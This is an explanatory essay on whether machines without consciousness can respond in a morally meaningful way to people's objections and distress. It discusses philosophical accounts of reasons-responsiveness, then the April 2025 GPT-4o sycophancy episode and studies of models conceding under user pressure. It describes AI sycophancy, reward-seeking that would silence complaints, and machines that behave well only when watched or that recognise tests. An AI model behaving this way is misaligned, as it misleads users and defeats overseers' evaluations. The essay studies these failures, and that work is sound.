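# Can machine intelligence without consciousness respond to other people's reactions in a morally meaningful way?

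## What does the question ask?

People show how others' conduct affects them by wincing, objecting, blaming, forgiving or thanking, and those around them usually notice and change what they are doing. Philosophers and researchers in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether an intelligent machine that has no experiences could respond to these reactions in a way that counts morally, or could only behave as though it did. The question draws on older debates about what consciousness is, what it means to act for a reason and who deserves blame.

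These debates bear on a simple example. A machine is standing on a woman's foot. She says that it is on her foot and that this hurts, and the machine steps off. The example is slightly adapted from the philosopher Carissa Véliz's *Moral zombies* (2021), in which a creature that has never felt pain stands on the foot.

If a man on a crowded bus had done the same, we would readily assume that he stopped because he heard he was hurting someone. But a lift door also reopens when it meets an arm, and nobody thinks the door is being considerate. The woman cannot tell from one movement whether the machine is more like the man or the door. What would have to be true of the machine for its step to be a moral response?

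### Two meanings of consciousness

An obvious answer is that the machine would have to be aware that it was hurting her, but "aware" is ambiguous. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) tried to clear up the ambiguity by distinguishing two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to see, hear, smell or be in pain. He thought that nobody could define it without circularity, and that the best anyone can do is point to examples. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech, whether or not anyone feels anything. Block compared confusing the two to a mistake made by experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence, who used a single term for heat and temperature. They found one source hotter when they tested by melting paraffin, and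 another hotter when they tested by melting ice.

Block's main illustration is blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex have blind areas in their field of view. They say they see nothing there, yet some can reliably tell a vertical line from a horizontal one when an experimenter presses them to guess. They do not use the information unprompted. A thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Several writers had concluded that consciousness must be what lets information guide rational action. Block objected that these patients lack both kinds of consciousness of what is in the blind area, so the cases cannot show that they fail to use the information because they lack experience rather than access. He then imagined a "superblindsighter", who sees nothing in the blind area but spontaneously knows what is there and can use that knowledge. No such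 patient seems to exist, but Block found nothing incoherent in the idea.

When the machine steps on the woman's foot, the signal that she is in pain might reach only a circuit that lifts its leg. In that case the machine is no better off than the guessing patient. If the information also reaches its memory, planning and speech, so that it watches where it treads for the rest of the afternoon and can explain why, then it has access consciousness of her pain. Whether it feels anything is a separate question. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) argues that a being could be a moral agent without any experience, but even she takes access consciousness to be plainly necessary. So nobody in this dispute needs to claim that a lift door responds to people in a morally meaningful way. They disagree about phenomenal consciousness, which is what "consciousness" means when the word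 stands alone.

Sentience is narrower than consciousness. A sentient being has experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Seeing a square, to take Semler's example, need not feel good or bad, so a being could in principle have visual experiences without ever enjoying or suffering anything. Véliz rests her argument on sentience because she thinks pleasure, pain and the emotions are the experiences that matter most for moral agency. A nonconscious system has no experiences at all, so it tests both her view and the broader view that morality requires some kind of experience.

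### The zombie

Real machines make poor test cases. Suppose a care robot steps off the woman's left foot and onto her right. Most people would refuse to call that a moral response, but the robot's clumsiness explains their refusal just as well as its lack of feeling does. Philosophers avoid this problem by imagining a zombie, a creature that functions exactly as a person does but has no experience. Semler describes one that touches a hot stove, screams and pulls its hand away as anyone would, but feels no pain. If a zombie stood on the woman's foot, it would step off, apologise and tread more carefully afterwards. A critic could not fault its conduct, so anyone who still denies that it responds morally must be relying on its lack of experience, and must explain why experience matters.

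Writers differ over what the zombie duplicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* uses the word for creatures physically identical to people, because philosophers wanted to use them to test physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical. For ethics, a functional duplicate is enough. Its inner states affect one another and its behaviour just as a person's do, whatever it is made of. David Chalmers, developing an idea of Block's, imagined tiny people taking over the work of a brain, each using a cell phone to pass on the signals of a single neuron. He needed to claim only that it makes sense to suppose the whole arrangement would feel nothing.

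Functionalists hold that mental states consist in causal roles, so anything that functions just as a person in pain does is in pain. On their view, zombies are impossible. Daniel Dennett argued that people who claim to conceive of a zombie underestimate how hard that is. Block thought it conceptually possible for a robot to be computationally identical to a person and lack experience, but he called this claim very controversial.

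If functionalists are right, a machine that functioned just as a person does would be conscious, so the purest version of the question is about a machine that couldn't exist. But the question can still be asked about a machine that handles protests and apologies much as people do, yet differs from them in so many other ways that even a functionalist would deny that it feels anything. Véliz puts present-day algorithms roughly in this category. She calls them functional moral zombies because they resemble people only in some tasks, though they already affect who gets a job, who loses one and who goes to jail.

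Researchers dispute whether existing AI systems are conscious. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) weighed the evidence from thirteen standpoints and found that it counts against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively. The question here is whether a system's response could be morally meaningful even if the system felt nothing, which can be considered without settling that dispute.

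### Agents and patients

Much of the debate about machine consciousness concerns how people ought to treat machines. That is a question about moral patients, beings whose treatment matters for their own sake. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, contrast moral patients with a wheelchair, which may matter a great deal morally, but only because of the person whose life it supports. They report that many philosophers think sentience is enough to make a being a moral patient, since suffering is against the interests of any being that can suffer. In the case of the woman, it matters that something is standing on her foot because she is a moral patient.

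The question in this case is whether the machine is a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. A baby, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Toddlers do act, but according to Semler they are not moral agents either, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness.

Agents that are not patients are harder to find. The nearest precedent is the corporation, which several theories count as a moral agent although the company itself feels nothing. But a company's members do feel, and a critic can say that the company's agency comes from them. Philosophers have traditionally assumed that all moral agents are also moral patients, and Semler accepts that her argument may conflict with this view. If being a patient requires consciousness and being an agent does not, there could be machines that owe people moral consideration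 but are owed none. Someone might then hold that the machine treated the woman rightly and that she would not wrong it by stamping on its foot. Some people will count this odd combination against the whole idea of a nonconscious moral agent, but it is not a contradiction.

### Fit, reasons and responsibility

The question of whether the machine responded morally combines at least three separate questions, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering different ones.

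One question is whether the machine's behaviour fits the woman's reaction. Getting off promptly fits, but asking her to lower her voice does not. An observer can judge this without having an opinion about consciousness, and a simple device can respond fittingly by accident or by design.

It is harder to tell from the outside whether the machine acted for the right reason. Véliz describes a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy groceries. The robot acts in accordance with ethics, but she argues that the person's struggle is not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction. She takes her standard from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who holds that people deserve praise for doing the right thing when they act for the reasons that make it right. Stepping off is right because the woman is in pain and does not want to be. A machine that moves because its owner scraps robots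 that attract complaints has done the right thing for some other reason.

The question is about reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise considerations as reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. Véliz doubts that a creature that has never felt pain is responding to the woman's reason when it steps off. Semler holds that such a creature can know enough about pain without having felt it.

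The question can also be about responsibility, or whether it would make sense to blame the machine if it had stayed on the woman's foot. Being responsible is different from behaving well. A man who stays on her foot out of spite behaves badly and is fully responsible for it. A four-year-old may get off her sister's foot because her sister is hurt, which is an excellent reason, but few parents would hold her responsible as they would an adult.

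Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders tried to loosen the link between agency and blame by distinguishing moral accountability from moral responsibility. In their view, an agent is accountable for some good or harm if it is the source of it, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Véliz rejects this distinction because, she argues, calling something a moral agent already treats it as a proper target of praise and blame. She also worries that blaming an algorithm lets the people who designed, commissioned and supervised it escape blame. For example, algorithms have helped for-profit colleges in the United States find poor and vulnerable people to recruit for expensive degrees of little value. This worry is a good reason to be careful about calling machines responsible, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could step off someone's foot for the right reason.

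Semler ties responsibility closely to the capacity to identify, respond to and understand moral reasons, so on her view a machine's having that capacity would be strong grounds for calling it responsible. She concedes that people who hold emotion-centred theories of responsibility will resist this step. One can therefore accept that the machine acted for the woman's sake and still deny that anyone could properly blame or thank it.

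### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Writers on AI often classify machines using the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Each kind has a counterpart in the foot case.

| Kind of agent | What it takes | Moor's example | On the woman's foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Actions with ethical consequences, whether anyone intends them or not | A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | Any machine heavy enough to hurt her |
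| Implicit ethical agent | A design with ethical considerations built in, typically for safety or security | A cash machine that pays out the right amount | A machine with a pressure sensor that lifts its leg off anything soft |
| Explicit ethical agent | The ability to process ethical information, judge what to do in varied situations and settle conflicts between principles | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots | A machine that counts her pain against staying put, and weighs it against dropping the piano it is carrying onto someone else |
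| Full ethical agent | All of that, with consciousness, free will and intentionality (having states that are about something) | A normal adult human | The man on the bus |

Moor thought explicit ethical agents act *from* ethics, not merely according to it. He urged researchers to aim for such agents and set aside full ethical agents, which might never exist as robots. He doubted that consciousness is necessary for all ethics. A chess computer plays well without consciousness because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well, and he saw no reason why an ethical robot should need more. In place of empathy, he proposed a database of human needs and the behaviour that reveals them, so that a robot could infer what people feel without feeling it. He took most seriously the objection that computers lacked common sense. Sixteen years later, Semler grants that some existing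 AI systems use even moral concepts accurately, but she does not commit to the claim that they possess them.

Moor's comparison with chess supports less than he wanted. A chess move is good or bad regardless of what led the player to make it, so the comparison works for judging whether a response fits. But Arpaly's standard depends on why the agent acted, and nothing in chess corresponds to that.

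Véliz claims that explicit and full ethical agents are the same category, since nothing without sentience could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. Her argument does not quite establish this, because Moor's full agents also have free will, which she deliberately leaves aside. At most, it could show that every explicit ethical agent is sentient. If that is true and the machine on the woman's foot feels nothing, it belongs in the same category as the cash machine, however well it talks about her pain.

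## When is adjusting to someone's reaction more than feedback?

Feedback occurs when the result of a system's action changes what that system does next. Thermostats rely on it, and so does a comedian who drops a joke that got no laughs. When the woman says that the machine is hurting her and it steps off, her words change its behaviour, so the exchange involves feedback. Whether it involves anything more depends on what the machine does with her words.

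### Four ways to get off a foot

The simplest machine gives a fixed response to a signal. For example, a machine standing on a woman's foot lifts its leg when its microphone picks up her cry. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids bumping into things. The vacuum cleaner does not distinguish an ankle from a chair leg, since it represents both only as obstacles. Experience does not change the response either. If the woman's cry is too quiet for the microphone, the machine will stay on her foot, and it will do the same next time unless an engineer adjusts it.

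Other machines learn from reward. The designers give the machine a score after each action, and it comes to favour the actions that have scored well. Semler illustrates this with a man called Brent, who shakes branches for coconuts. One branch always drops three and another always drops five, so he eventually prefers the second. Suppose a machine loses points whenever someone complains. After treading on people's feet enough times, it will learn to get off them quickly. It represents how well getting off tends to score, and only a change in the scores will change what it does. If its owner began to award points for complaints, it would learn to tread on people's feet deliberately.

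A more sophisticated machine predicts people's states. Semler describes learning systems that work out which situations each action is likely to lead to, then choose the course with the greatest total reward over several steps. She reports the philosopher Patrick Butlin's view that such systems act for reasons in a minimal sense, because facts about what will happen count for or against an action, given the system's goal. When people are involved, those facts include what they feel and are about to do. The machine might work out that the woman is in pain, that she will shout if it stays another two seconds and that an apology will calm her down. This is cognitive empathy, the ability to correctly represent what another person feels or thinks. New information about her changes the machine's behaviour at once, without further practice. But con men are good at this too, and how they use what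 they know depends on their goals.

Finally, a machine could treat the reaction as evidence of a reason. When she says "That hurts", it represents her pain as a reason to move from where it is standing. Other evidence of the same pain would have the same effect, and learning that she is rehearsing a play would weaken the case for moving. The machine changes its conduct when the reasons change, as far as it can detect them.

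Some reactions do more than provide evidence. If an adult patient refuses an injection, her refusal is itself a reason not to give it, even if she is wrong about the risks. A machine that treated her refusal only as evidence of how much the needle would hurt would miss most of what she meant.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

It is hard to say what it means for a machine to treat something as a reason. Fischer and Ravizza wrote about people in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), but their account is precise enough to apply to machines. They separate receptivity, which is recognising reasons, from reactivity, which is choosing according to those reasons.

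Fischer and Ravizza reject two simple standards for moral responsibility. The first, which requires an agent to act on every sufficient reason, is too strong because it would excuse a man who knows he should get off someone's foot but stays there out of laziness. The second is too weak because it requires only that the agent act differently in at least one scenario where there was sufficient reason to. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who meets this second standard but still does not seem responsible, a difficulty Fischer and Ravizza call the problem of strange patterns.

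Their own standard, moderate reasons-responsiveness, is in between. It applies to the "mechanism" that produced the action, meaning the kind of process involved, such as ordinary deliberation. We keep that mechanism the same and consider how the agent would behave in other circumstances. The agent must be quite receptive to reasons, recognising a range of them, some moral, in a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who knows the agent's values and beliefs. The standard requires very little reactivity, since the agent need only react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise in one possible scenario.

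Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, use the example of Super Bowl tickets to explain why an agent's responses to reasons must form a pattern. Eric regards a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a ticket. If he would not also regard $1,001 or $5,000 as a reason not to buy, he has not understood what is wrong with $1,000. Similarly, a machine that stops when it hears "that hurts" but carries on through "that really hurts" and "you're breaking my toe" has matched a phrase and shows no sign of recognising the person's pain as a reason to stop.

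Coates and Swenson illustrate minimal reactivity with Marcia, who promised to collect a friend from the airport but was too depressed to get off the couch. She knew she ought to go. If someone had credibly offered her a million dollars to leave the apartment, or if it had caught fire, the same depressed reasoning would have led her to leave. That is enough to make her responsible to some degree. She is less responsible than Thomas, who broke the same promise to watch a favourite film, because circumstances would have to differ much more for her than for him to act on a good reason. Some critics think reacting in a single scenario is too low a bar, and Coates and Swenson take no firm position on where to set it.

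Their idea that reactivity comes in degrees is useful for thinking about machines. Suppose a machine ignores the woman's pain but would step off her foot if the building were on fire. Because even this machine is reactive to something, we learn more by asking how much it takes to change its behavior than by asking whether anything would.

*Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues from psychopathy that receptivity to reasons divides into at least two sub-systems, and that reactivity probably does too. If so, a machine that is very good at weighing prices might still be very bad at weighing pain, so a tester would have to check each separately.

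Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three components. The agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, recognise them as reasons, and be able to change its decision accordingly. In her example, Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. He has noticed the relevant feature if the danger to the bystander stands out to him as morally important. He has recognised a reason if he counts that danger against the quick route. Someone can be capable of one but struggle with the other, as when a man knows that causing pain is wrong but has trouble telling from someone's face that she is in pain.

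Semler calls the last component regulative control. Someone dividing money between two people has this control if she would divide the money differently after learning that one had stolen from the other. This is more demanding than Fischer and Ravizza's single scenario, because her decision has to vary with the reasons.

Semler adds in her thesis that noticing must happen without prompting. She imagines a chatbot that can classify breaking a promise as a moral violation and a left-handed handshake as a conventional one, but only when a user asks. If it overlooks a broken promise mid-conversation, it has the concepts but lacks the sensitivity. The machine on the woman's foot would be in a similar position if it could write a good essay on why people shouldn't step on each other.

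### The honest shopkeeper

An agent can have all these capacities and not use them. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child who would not notice being overcharged. He is honest because other customers would notice, and a reputation for cheating is bad for trade. Kant thought such honesty had no moral worth. The shopkeeper may understand that cheating a child is wrong, and he might refuse to do it even if it became profitable, but that is not his reason for charging the child a fair price.

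The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. *Moral Worth and Normative Ethics* presents Arpaly's condition for praise, that the two must be the same, as both necessary and sufficient for an action to have moral worth. A shopkeeper who charges a child a fair price for the sake of his profits does not meet this condition, since the price is right because the child is entitled to honest treatment.

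In an example from Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), you respond to a moral reason if you help someone out of concern for them, but not if you help because their requests are annoying and you want them to stop. For a machine that loses points when people complain, complaints are like those annoying requests. It could end them by getting off the woman's foot or by switching off the microphone.

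Semler makes the same objection to chatbots that have undergone preference training, in which developers adjust a language model to produce answers that get higher ratings from people or from a model of people's judgments. She compares such a chatbot to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, she points out, training would have produced a sexist chatbot. She concludes that the chatbot tracks people's judgments, and tracks what makes an answer right only to the extent that those judgments do.

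Her comparison fits a system that is working out what its audience will like, but the argument from training does not show that the chatbot is doing this. Many decent people would have turned out worse with worse parents, and we don't conclude that they are only trying to please their parents. It matters more how the finished system behaves if it learns that this particular audience would enjoy the joke, and we need experiments to find that out.

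Arpaly's *Moral Worth* also distinguishes two motives for doing the right thing, which makes her condition harder to meet than it looks. Someone can do the right thing because it protects another person's wellbeing or respects their autonomy, or because it is right. Many philosophers want to give credit for both, but Arpaly argues that at most one of these motives can give an action moral worth.

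This is a problem for one of Semler's examples. She argues that a nonconscious agent acts for a moral reason if it helps a stranger because it believes that helping is right and desires to do what is right. Arpaly's condition requires the agent to help because of the stranger's need, since that is what makes helping right. Semler could easily change the example, because she also allows that a nonconscious agent can desire that other people be well off. But a machine that looked up each action in a table of permitted and forbidden acts would not meet Arpaly's condition, even if every entry were correct.

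### The crying child

Véliz describes a programmer who doesn't want a machine to make people suffer and so builds it to avoid making them frown or cry. The machine tracks these measurable signs as a proxy for suffering. It will behave tolerably well much of the time, but children often cry when a nurse vaccinates them, and the nurse ought to vaccinate them anyway.

Some invented numbers illustrate what goes wrong. Suppose the injection causes 2 units of visible distress. Without it, the child has a 1% risk of an illness that would cause 1,000 units of suffering at home, where the machine wouldn't see it. For simplicity, assume that the vaccine removes the risk entirely and that a unit of distress from the injection is as bad as a unit of suffering from the illness.

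If the machine minimises tears, it doesn't vaccinate the child, because vaccinating causes 2 units and not vaccinating causes 0. If it minimises harm instead, it compares those 2 units with a 1% risk of an illness that causes 1,000, an expected harm of 10, and vaccinates. It would stop vaccinating only if the risk of illness fell below 0.2%, where the expected harm of not vaccinating is less than 2.

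Suppose the machine that minimises tears will also visit the child at home, and expects to see all 1,000 units of suffering if the illness comes. It too then calculates 10 units of expected suffering without the vaccine against 2 with it, so it vaccinates. Tears are a bad guide in the original case because the worst harm happens where the machine cannot see it. If every harm showed on someone's face in the clinic, nobody could tell the two machines apart by watching them.

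The programmer might add an exception, so that the machine ignores crying when it vaccinates children. Véliz replies that the machine will still be pursuing proxies and will go wrong in situations nobody foresaw. The example supports her. A child will also cry when someone sets her broken arm, but the exception covers only vaccination. Another child may already be fully immune, with no risk of illness. The machine with the exception would still inject her, causing 2 units of distress for no benefit, whereas the machine that minimises harm would not.

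But even this machine depends on a number that someone supplied. Semler discusses a real system of this kind, MedEthEx, which its developers described in 2006. For each training case, an expert in biomedical ethics estimated how strongly the duties to respect autonomy, avoid harm and do good applied, and the system learned from those estimates to choose between actions. It could not have gone into a hospital room and found out which duties were at stake. Harm is also not all that matters. If an adult patient refuses the vaccine, a machine is not entitled to inject her just because 10 is more than 2.

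### Four tests

In ordinary life, a good reason to stop usually comes with a complaint, an onlooker and a familiar sign of distress. A tester has to separate these to find out which one a machine is responding to.

**The victim is silent.** Suppose the machine is on the foot of a man who can't speak or grimace because of a stroke. Semler argues that it matters whether an agent gets the morally relevant information, but not how. The man's pain is as good a reason to move as the woman's, and the machine could infer it from its own weight and the position of his foot.

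**The reaction is unjustified.** A boy takes his younger brother's pocket money and howls when the machine returns it to the brother. His distress is real, and the machine ought to check whether he has information it lacks. If he doesn't, it should not give him the money. A machine that never gave way to anyone would also refuse him, so a fair test needs a second boy who howls just as loudly because the machine has made a mistake. Together, the two cases test Semler's regulative control.

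The test for Kant's shopkeeper is how he acts when nobody is watching. This test works on a machine only if the machine has good reason to believe that nobody will ever find out what it did. If the machine suspects it is being tested, then as far as it can tell, somebody is watching.

**The usual sign is separated from the harm.** Véliz's clinic is one example. In another, a nurse tells the machine that a patient's brain injury makes him laugh when he is in pain. From then on, the machine should stop when he laughs, but not when other patients do. This is the sort of intelligible pattern Fischer and Ravizza look for.

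The four ways of adjusting should produce different results. In the table, the first machine responds to cries, the second has learned from a penalty for complaints, and the third predicts people's states to avoid complaints.

| How the machine adjusts | Victim silent | Reaction unjustified | Nobody watching | Sign separated from harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Stays on his foot | Gives way | Behaves as usual | Ignores the laughing patient |
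| Learning from reward | Stays on his foot | Gives way | Takes care until it learns that no penalty follows | Ignores the laughing patient until he complains |
| Predicting people's states | Knows that he is in pain, and stays | Gives way if this is the easiest way to end the protest | Stops taking care | Knows that he is in pain, but stops only if he might complain |
| Treating reactions as evidence of reasons | Gets off | Checks, then keeps to its decision | Takes the same care | Stops when he laughs |

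No single test is enough. The vacuum cleaner behaves equally well whether or not anyone is home, and the simplest machine would move off the silent man's foot if it had a pressure sensor. The machine that predicts people's states fails in a more disturbing way, because it detects the pain but stays where it is, and better cognitive empathy would not change that.

If a machine passed all four tests over many varied cases, we would have strong evidence that complaints, approval, surveillance and familiar signs were not controlling its conduct. It would have shown much of the receptivity that Fischer and Ravizza require, and some reactivity. We still couldn't be certain that it met Arpaly's condition, because its designers might have rewarded it for passing these very tests. It would then be like a shopkeeper who has learned to recognise inspectors in disguise. Testers can make this less likely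 by using cases the designers did not anticipate, but they cannot rule it out. We face the same uncertainty about other people and usually accept it.

Passing these tests would not show whether the machine felt anything. A philosophical zombie would do as well as the person it duplicates, and many people with rich emotional lives would fail the test in which nobody is watching. Passing would also not be enough to make the machine responsible, because Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own. If a remote operator hears the woman and presses a button to lift the machine's leg, the operator, not the machine, has responded to her.

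Failure is ambiguous too, since someone who has trouble reading faces may miss a patient's pain and be horrified to learn of it. The tester should therefore tell the machine what it missed. If the machine then changes what it is doing, it probably just hadn't noticed. If it repeats the information accurately but carries on as before, the fault is in recognising the information as a reason to change or in acting on that reason.

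### Is it still following a proxy?

Véliz would not be satisfied by a machine that passed, because she argues that algorithms respond to instructions, which can at best be proxies for moral reasons. She links this to the view that morality cannot be codified, and compares morality to know-how rather than knowledge of facts. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser had used the same view in 2015 to argue that machines cannot make moral judgments. Gudmunsen reports that they define morality as codifiable if someone with no moral education could competently apply a set of universal rules in any situation. If no such rules exist, a machine that can only follow rules will eventually go wrong.

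Semler replies that this would be a problem with how people program machines, and has nothing to do with consciousness. Instead of following a rulebook, a nonconscious agent could deliberate much as people do. The zombie example supports her view, because a zombie handles unforeseen cases as well as a person does and has no more need of a complete list of moral rules. Véliz in effect allows for this, since she presents her worry about proxies as a practical one, that engineers may never build a full functional equivalent of a human moral agent.

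The word "programmed" also covers two different things. A programmer may write a rule about crying children, or may write instructions for learning, which tell the system how to adjust a very large number of internal values using examples. The second system still carries out exact instructions at the lowest level, but a nurse's neurons obey the laws of chemistry, and nobody concludes from this that she is applying a rulebook to her patients. Véliz's argument works only if the moral decision itself consists in following a rule, and in a system that learned from examples it may not.

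Semler does not think that learning alone solves the problem. Her thesis argues that systems that learn from human behaviour will probably pick up human biases, and that systems that learn from ratings will track ratings. Children also begin with scolding and praise, but they later question the principles they were taught, and she doubts that training by pattern recognition and human ratings can give a machine that ability. She and Véliz therefore agree that the systems they discuss follow proxies, but they disagree about why, and so about whether a better machine could do more without feeling anything. Semler's evidence on this point comes mostly from language models of 2023 and 2024, so we can infer little from it about what later models can do.

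Gudmunsen imagines a Moral Decision Machine as a counterexample to the argument from codifiability. The machine has a vast database of moral decisions people have made and the situations in which they made them. Faced with a hostage crisis, it finds a past crisis that matches in every relevant respect and does what the human negotiator did. When the situation changes, it searches again. Nobody has given it any moral principles, yet it would act about as well as people do. Gudmunsen argues that it responds to the same moral reasons as the negotiator, because the facts of a situation determine what moral reasons there are, and the machine responds to the same facts.

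The example shows that a machine could behave well without moral rules, but it is less convincing as an example of responding to reasons. The facts about the hostages were the negotiator's reasons, but the machine uses them only to find a match. If the negotiator in the record had taken a bribe to let a hostage die, the machine would copy that too. What somebody once did is another proxy, although a much better one than tears. Gudmunsen also denies that the machine is a moral agent, arguing that it defers to other people's moral judgments and so cannot be responsible.

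People rely on proxies too. A nurse cannot observe a patient's pain directly, so she judges it from his face, his words and his pulse, each of which can mislead her. But she can notice when a sign has stopped being reliable and look for a better one. If a machine could do this too, including in situations its designers never considered, it would no longer be making the mistake that Véliz illustrates with the crying child.

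Véliz could still say that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, so even a perfect estimate of the child's suffering would not matter to it. She may be right, but she needs a separate argument about feeling. The vaccination example cannot provide one, because a loving father who cancels his daughter's injection as soon as she starts to cry makes the same mistake as the machine.

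## What do language models do when people object, plead or approve?

People's reactions reach a language model in two ways. Developers train it on people's ratings of its answers, which changes the model itself. Users also object, plead or say thank you during a conversation, which changes only the text that the model works from. The second way is closer to what happens when the woman tells the machine that it is on her foot.

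### Ratings and replies

A language model produces text one fragment at a time. What it produces depends on a very large number of internal values, or weights, which its developers set by training. They first train it on a huge body of text and then usually give it preference training. People look at two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score, and they want the scores to predict what people pick. The usual formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model:

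P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score.

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.7, the difference is 0.5 and the formula gives A a 62% chance of being preferred. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula has no term for raters' reasons, so if they prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one 62 times in 100, the flattering answer will end up about half a point ahead, whether they found it more useful or nicer to hear.

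Training then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. People tend to favour agreement, so this can produce sycophancy, a tendency to put agreeing with users or flattering them ahead of accuracy or good judgment. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work according to which such training amplifies agreement whenever the reward favours agreeing with users over correcting them.

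A language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. If a user writes "That's wrong, and you've upset me", the model computes its next reply from the whole transcript, including her message, so it can respond at once to an objection it has never been rewarded or penalised for. Nothing carries over to the next conversation unless the product saves it or the developer later trains on it. Preference training resembles the machine that learns from a penalty for complaints, but the finished model could be doing something more sophisticated. It might treat an objection as evidence that it has made a mistake, or only as a sign of what the user would like to hear.

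### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, giving users' approval more influence over the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

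The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked like improvements, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no figures for how much each change contributed.

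OpenAI's routine tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because users were pleased. No test before release had measured sycophancy. Afterwards OpenAI promised to add such tests, to block releases over behaviour problems even when other test results were good, and to let volunteers try some models early. In a separate post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would also refine its training to steer the model away from sycophancy.

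A thumbs-up, like a child's tears, is a proxy. It usually accompanies a good answer, but it misleads when people like an answer that is bad for them. Asking more users whether they liked the update could not have exposed this, because the problem was partly that they did like it.

Developers could reward models for good arguments instead of approval, but this can go wrong too. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that argued about moral dilemmas from assigned positions, such as utilitarianism, in a tournament it judged itself. Its ratings of arguments resembled those of human annotators. But rewarding the winning arguments made the model more decisive and easier to sway, without improving its moral judgment.

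### When users insist

In the simplest pushback experiments, the user gives the model no reason to change its answer. Yang and colleagues put 200 questions to eight models from eight developers, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. After the first answer, a scripted user pressed three times for a particular reply, more insistently each time. Two other models graded 103,939 replies. The table leaves out conversations in which the model endorsed the user's position before the user stated it.

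| What the user pressed for | Share of conversations in which the model's last reply endorsed it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that a single clue refutes | 6.4% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that takes at least four clues to refute | 29.7% |
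| A personal choice | 77.0% |

Many of these concessions had more to do with not knowing the answer than with yielding to pressure. On hard puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they could not solve the puzzle and 3.5% when they could. When two of the models retook the test with maximum reasoning, their concession rates on hard puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

In a personal choice, what someone wants is itself a reason, so the 77% may be less alarming than it looks. A friend who has no view about which of two good jobs you should take may sincerely back the one you say you want. The endorsement would count as sycophancy only if it persisted when the choice was clearly bad for the person, and we can't tell from the overall rate how often that happened.

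Yang and colleagues also had the user express joy or despair in some conversations before making exactly the same demand. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time, and emotional appeals succeeded slightly less often. This is desirable for most of the questions, because a user's despair has no bearing on whether an answer is correct. But only five of the 200 items were moral scenarios, so we can't tell from this result whether the models would take despair seriously where it mattered.

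In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) chose situations where giving way is more obviously a matter of conduct. One user wants a doctor's note for a sick day he did not take, and by the third message his job is at risk. Another is leaving nursing school in her last semester to sell things on Etsy, and asks the model to just be happy for her. Parikh tested sixty models from thirteen developers on three such scenes, then tested mostly the same models on six more. The models gave way in 22% of the first set of conversations and 34% of the second.

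Newer and more capable models gave way less often. The correlation between a model's score on a public index of capability and its rate of giving way was −0.64 in the first set and −0.69 in the second. Capability and release date were too closely linked for Parikh to tell which mattered. In the second set, Anthropic's models gave way in 7% of conversations, xAI's in 12%, OpenAI's in 38%, Google's in 44% and Meta's in 58%, although most of this spread came from one turn in one scene. The first set showed no statistically significant difference between developers.

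These rates depend on Parikh's judgment of what a model should insist on. In the nursing scene, most current models warned the user twice and then apologised for having warned her. Parikh counts this as giving way but accepts that many readers will find it reasonable. Anthropic's models often named what the user was feeling but still repeated the warning and suggested something else, roughly as a good nurse does with a frightened patient who wants to skip an injection.

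### Does a good argument work better than a bare objection?

A model that never gave way would do very well in both of these experiments, but it would also fail to correct real mistakes when people pointed them out. A more telling comparison is between objections with and without a good reason.

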